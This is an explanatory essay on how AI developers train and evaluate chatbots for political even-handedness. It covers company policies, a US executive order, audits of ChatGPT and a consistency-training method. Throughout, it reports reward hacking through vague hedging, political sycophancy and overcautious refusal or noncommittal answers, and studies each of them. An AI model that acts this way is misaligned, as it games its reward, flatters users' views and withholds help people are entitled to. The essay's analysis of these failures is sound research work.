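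A model can also earn a reward for fairness by being vague. Suppose a user asks whether her city should make buses free. A good reticent answer explains what free fares would cost, who would gain and what the choice depends on, then lets her decide. A poor one tells her that the issue is complex and that people feel strongly on both sides. A judge that checks only for political slant will give both answers full marks, although the poor one is much easier to write and almost useless. This hedging is reward hacking, like the goodbyes from the chatbot that Meta trained on hearts.

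### Why companies want neutral chatbots

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction" because people use it to learn and explore ideas, which works only if they trust it to be objective. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) puts more weight on the user's independence. Anthropic thinks people don't want a chatbot to patronise them or press an opinion on them, and that a model which argues more persuasively for one side fails to help them form their own judgements.

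Other companies have similar policies. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares the leading developers' rules before the US midterm elections. It found that Google, for example, wants its tools to be neutral and to offer a range of perspectives. The paper documents the policies but does not test whether the models follow them.

The US government has added a commercial reason for developers to train models to avoid controversial positions. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan and must not favour "ideological dogmas", of which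 the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order doesn't require models to avoid controversial subjects. It lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), and it allows exceptions for national security systems. But it also directs agencies to include the principles in their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the terms and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor must pay for removing its model.

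In *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, Roytburg (2025) connects Anthropic's post with this pressure and with accusations of liberal bias from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. However, Anthropic had been training for even-handedness since early 2024, well before the order.

### Do ratings favour each user's own politics?

Training on user ratings could work against neutrality. Suppose half of a chatbot's users lean left and half lean right. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers that lean their way, 60% of balanced answers and 30% of answers that lean the other way. If the model can't tell who is asking, a slanted answer gets a thumbs-up 55% of the time, so training favours the balanced answer. But if the conversation reveals the user's politics, an answer that leans the user's way gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time, so training favours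 political sycophancy.

The evidence for such a preference is mostly indirect. Sharma et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. found that people tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. But their data covered much more than party politics, and neither team trained a model on political ratings.

There is some direct evidence that a chatbot's answers vary with its user's politics. Researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the midterms for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Each participant's account was used to ask the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could allow for the ordinary variation between answers to the same question. Two judge models rated every answer's slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican).

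With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on that scale. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

The team repeated the test about a week after the election with 167 users, asking whom they should have voted for. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), the lean towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, and this time it could have been chance (p = 0.07). ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of the candidates it named were Democrats. Both sets of results are preliminary.

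These audits tested memory, not training on ratings. A model trained to please users might use its memory of them this way, but so might a model designed only to give relevant answers. For example, if a user has often asked about childcare, an answer that focuses on childcare policy may suit her and also favour one party.

### Anthropic's character training

*Claude's Character* (Anthropic, 2024) describes character training, a method Anthropic uses to reward even-handedness. Researchers write a list of traits. For each trait, Claude generates user messages to which the trait is relevant, writes several answers to each message, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. Researchers train a reward model on these rankings and use it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The method needs no human ratings, although researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

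Anthropic has published some of the political traits it has trained models on since early 2024. Under one, Claude should answer so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal. Under another, Claude should discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides, because "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Under a third, Claude should not push people to challenge their own views.

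The reward model therefore learns a written description of good conduct instead of users' reactions. This should protect it from users' wish for agreement, but not from Claude's errors. If Claude, when ranking its answers, mistakes a hedged answer for a balanced one, the reward model will learn the same mistake.

Anthropic reinforces the training with a system prompt. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms, stay factually accurate, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in words that their supporters would accept. Anthropic says the prompt can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof.

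### The paired-prompt test

To measure the result, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and one defending the Republicans'. A judge model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused. The set has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes.

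In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which may have affected the comparison.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also says three outside organisations are helping with a broader review of how Claude handles free expression, including political conversations. Its test for election policies used 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. A model that refused every request would fail half the test, so excessive caution would lower its score.

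The even-handedness score offers less protection against vague answers. It requires helpful answers to both requests, but whether two equally vague answers count as helpful depends on the judge.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI measures bias one answer at a time. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that run from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, then scored the tested models' answers for five faults:

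- dismissing the user's viewpoint for political reasons
- amplifying the political slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for one side
- refusing a political question without a good reason

OpenAI found that the three most common faults were amplifying the question's slant, which is a form of political sycophancy, expressing personal opinions, and covering an issue one-sidedly. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount, especially when they leaned liberal. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (very biased), GPT-4o scored 0.107 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

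It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. That figure includes answers on nonpolitical topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

### Models grading models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself and competing models in Anthropic's test, and a GPT-5 model graded GPT-5 in OpenAI's. A press commentary, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that the grading model was trained on sources full of opinions, and that outsiders can't easily evaluate the findings without knowing more about how OpenAI wrote and sorted its questions.

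Anthropic checked some of its grades with other models. For even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the sampled pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But judge models may agree because they share a bias.

When the judge models disagreed, hedging was part of the reason. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one said little more than that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives. Claude marked such pairs down. A model trained on rewards from a judge that passes these pairs, as GPT-5 sometimes did, could learn to write answers like the poor one about buses.

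### Political Consistency Training

In May 2026, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a colleague at Berkeley published a method designed to prevent this. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses bias that no single answer reveals. For instance, a model may criticise Christianity at length but answer the same request about Islam with caveats, and either answer might seem reasonable alone.

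The researchers started with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept about 500 topics with a clear left-right division in American politics. They used these topics to make 500 open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", and 500 one-sided prompts that ask how good or bad a position, policy or person is. A separate judge scores each kind of prompt's responses.

For every open-ended prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers in advance, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The balance judge places the model's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint. It also scores the answer's substance from 0 to 2, and the reward is the product

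$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{substance}}.$$

For balance, an answer at the midpoint gets 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. For substance, a substantive answer gets 3 points, a fence-sitting one 1 and a broken one 0. The last column shows what the scores would be if the researchers had added these points.

| Answer | Balance | Substance | Multiplied | Added |
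|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Slightly slanted but substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted but substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the scores for balance and substance were added, an evasive answer would earn as much as a substantive answer with a slight slant, and a broken answer would earn as much as a strongly slanted one. Multiplying the scores gives balance very little credit without substance. An evasive answer still scores higher than a strongly slanted one, but it now scores far below the best answer.

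For one-sided prompts, a helpfulness judge scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the rewards ranged from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, so only the differences between rewards affected training.

The test covered 50 pairs of subjects, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce, and Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel. The model received 1,000 paired requests to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is. GPT-5.5, which was not used in the training, judged the answers.

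| Model | Balance of tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without its system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% |

The trained model had the best average under all four judges that Phan and colleagues tried, although its balance score ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the judge. On Anthropic's paired-prompt test, which uses quite different requests, its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. When it had to choose between US policy proposals, its choices became more centrist but stayed left of centre.

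The helpfulness score doesn't compare how much a model helps each side, although the paper calls it "Helpfulness Consistency". The judge scores each answer separately and the researchers average the results, so a model that always helped one side and half-helped the other would still score 75%. The balance score also depends on the reference answers. If Gemini's left-wing versions are more extreme than its right-wing ones, the midpoint between them leans left, and training teaches the model to treat that lean as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked that the reference answers differed clearly in the requested directions, but they used a model for that check too.

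### Why one reward is not enough

Phan and colleagues argue that rewarding balance alone would teach a model uniform caution. With only the balance points, a noncommittal answer scores 4, the same as an excellent balanced answer. It is also safer, because an answer with real content can easily tilt one way. If a substantive answer is balanced half the time and slightly slanted the other half, it averages 3 points, so training moves the model towards noncommittal answers. With the multiplied reward, the substantive answer averages 9 points and the noncommittal one still gets 4.

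Rewarding helpfulness alone encourages one-sided answers. When a user asks how bad gun control is, the highest-scoring answer accepts the premise and argues it forcefully. The helpfulness judge never compares this answer with the one about gun rights, so the model isn't penalized for using harsh language about one and mild language about the other.

The paper's main results don't include a model trained on just one of the two rewards, so they don't show how strong these effects are. But some existing models resemble the two patterns. Claude 3 Opus scored 48.6% for balance and 24.4% for helpfulness, while Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 31.1% for balance and 82.9% for helpfulness.

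Instructions can produce the same trade-off. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the neutrality instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, balance rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so their average barely changed. Anthropic might not see all of that fall in helpfulness as a problem, because the judge penalises a model for adding caveats to a one-sided request, and Anthropic may want some of those caveats.

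### Other ways to steer political answers

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, looked for a way to train a model on biased examples without it copying the bias. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on slanted articles, each with a label for the slant, such as "strong progressive". When they used the model, they gave it the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the loss. The model that judged even-handedness came from the same family as the one that wrote the articles.

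Rubrics give developers finer control. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 separately scored criteria. They scored liberal and conservative argument separately because a single score for net slant wouldn't distinguish an answer that develops both sides from one that develops neither. They then changed the weights on those two criteria and trained three models to imitate the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt. Raising the conservative weight and lowering the liberal one made all three models more conservative, even on topics they hadn't trained on.

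The rubric also revealed a hidden incentive for sycophancy. When the researchers fitted the weights to one model's own rankings of answers, sycophancy received a positive weight, although the principles discourage it. Penalising it made the models less likely to change their rating of a text based on whether the user liked it. Gaebler and colleagues note that they selected from a fixed set of answers, so they don't know whether a model would learn to exploit these rewards during reinforcement learning.

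### Is it easier to avoid a fault than to reach excellence?

Phan and colleagues' results support the view that it is. With about 1,000 prompts and no human labels, a 14-billion-parameter model overtook much larger commercial models on both measures. Motwani and colleagues' fiction model improved too, but it still lost to a larger model most of the time.

A fault is usually easier to describe than excellence. A judge can compare the answers to two opposing requests, and a perfect score means only that the model treated both equally. Nobody can set a similar upper limit for an essay. Judges also seem to find faults more reliably than they recognise outstanding writing, as Ying and colleagues' tests of reward models suggested.

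Some evidence points the other way. The Qwen model's balance score was only 61.5% after training, so subtle bias is hard to remove completely. Developers must also avoid several faults at once, and reducing slant can increase hedging. Training on slanted text lowered the even-handedness of Harris and colleagues' baseline by 32 points, so later training can bring a fault back. Li and colleagues at Meta made large gains in fiction using expert examples, at least by a model's scores and the researchers' own preferences.

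None of these teams trained one model towards both goals with the same effort and had people judge the results. The claim is plausible, especially for faults that a judge can define by comparison, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### Does reticence make a model duller elsewhere?

Training a model to be reticent about controversial topics could also affect its answers on other subjects if it learns a general habit of avoiding commitment. A user might ask which of two opening lines is better and be told that each has its strengths. Claude's reluctance to push people to challenge their own views could, if it spread to other subjects, also make Claude a less useful critic of a weak essay.

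Training on political answers can change a model's behaviour on other questions. Phan and colleagues asked their model to trade off the lives of people from different racial groups. Before training, the value it implicitly placed on the other groups differed from the value it placed on white people by a factor of about 38 on average. After training, the factor was about 3. This side effect was welcome, but the same kind of training could also spread unwelcome habits.

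Other results give some reassurance, but they don't isolate the effect of training models to avoid controversial positions. Gaebler and colleagues changed which political side models favoured rather than training them to hold back. They found that scores for general knowledge and for following instructions stayed broadly stable, although some trained models scored below the originals. Anthropic reported in 2024 that many people found Claude 3 more engaging, and it believes character training may be part of the reason, but that training also rewarded curiosity and open-mindedness.

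Phan and colleagues say their method preserves overall helpfulness, but the tests in their main results measure political bias and how the model values different people. None of these works tests whether training for reticence makes stories, toasts or criticism less original. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, only one of them for reticence, and asking experts to compare the copies' non-political writing without knowing which copy wrote it.

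### Can a model withhold its opinion and still reason?

A model can explain the costs and benefits of free buses without recommending them. Anthropic relies on this distinction when it asks Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints without giving its own opinion.

Claude Opus 4.7's results suggest that training can teach a model to avoid controversial positions. In Phan and colleagues' test, its helpfulness was 89.6% when the request began "Argue that" and 89.0% when the user asked for supporting evidence, but 38.9% when the user said "Tell me how good" or "how bad" something is. Unlike a request to argue a case, "tell me" can sound like a request for the model's own verdict, so Claude may have been withholding opinions rather than arguments. Phan and colleagues attribute the drop only to a trained habit of refusing open-ended requests. Their own training rewards direct answers to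 both kinds of request, so it teaches balance and helpfulness more than reticence.

The distinction can also fail in practice. A model that has learned to avoid verdicts may also leave out the judgments that lead to them, such as which of two studies is better. A judge like GPT-5 in Anthropic's check might not detect the omission. A model can also influence an opinion without stating one, as in the Princeton audit, where memory changed what ChatGPT emphasised even though ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote.

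A model that refuses to give a verdict can still have a leaning. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports a study by Convovo, a research and design studio. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok first declined to recommend candidates in the 2026 midterms. When the researchers used the developer versions and demanded a single name, OpenAI's model chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok chose Republicans in 92%. OpenAI replied that such a prompt doesn't reflect how people use ChatGPT. The figures therefore shouldn't be treated as typical answers, but they are still evidence of a leaning. According to the study's leader, Tapan Parikh, the two models also searched for different issues. The leaning could therefore affect an answer that names no candidate.

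### Should models state conclusions on contested questions?

Some questions remain politically contested after the evidence has become strong. The argument for stating a conclusion in such cases is that a balanced summary misleads people. If nine good studies find that a policy failed and one weak study finds that it worked, an answer that gives both sides equal space misrepresents the research. Phan and colleagues themselves list false balance as a manipulation technique, because it makes a fringe view look as well supported as a consensus.

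Training a model to avoid controversial positions can also make it less honest. In 2024, Anthropic argued that models pick up opinions in training, so a model that claims to have none appears more objective than it is. It also rejected training models to hold "middle" views, because centrism is a political position too. One of the traits it published for Claude at the time was a willingness to disagree with views Claude considers unethical, extreme or factually mistaken. Users can also check a model's conclusion and reasons if it states them, whereas a slant in emphasis is hard to notice.

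Training a model to avoid controversial positions may also limit the quality of its writing. Many of the best essays on public questions reach a conclusion and defend it, and a model that never does so may be unable to write such an essay in its own voice.

Supporters of reticence reply that the model's judgement of the evidence may itself be biased. In the Convovo study, the two companies' models named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, so at least one of them was usually giving poor advice or applying values the user might not share. A chatbot also talks to far more people than any columnist does. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment with 935 voters in which brief conversations with language models reduced stated support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters.

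These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because choosing a candidate depends on the voter's values, while many of the questions behind the choice are factual. If good studies show that free fares increased ridership in most of the cities that tried them, a model could report that and leave the user to decide whether the gain is worth the money. Anthropic's instructions and OpenAI's definition of one-sided coverage both allow this, since they call for several perspectives only where there is no consensus or where several views are legitimate. But somebody must still decide which questions meet that condition, and political opponents often disagree about that too.

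Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and others, which found that training models for truthfulness made them lean left. The true statements used as examples may have been slanted, or the facts on those topics may have favoured the left more often. Either way, training towards the midpoint would reduce the lean, but if the facts caused it, the model would also become less accurate. A developer who rewards balance therefore needs a separate measure of accuracy, which the reward in Political Consistency Training does not include.
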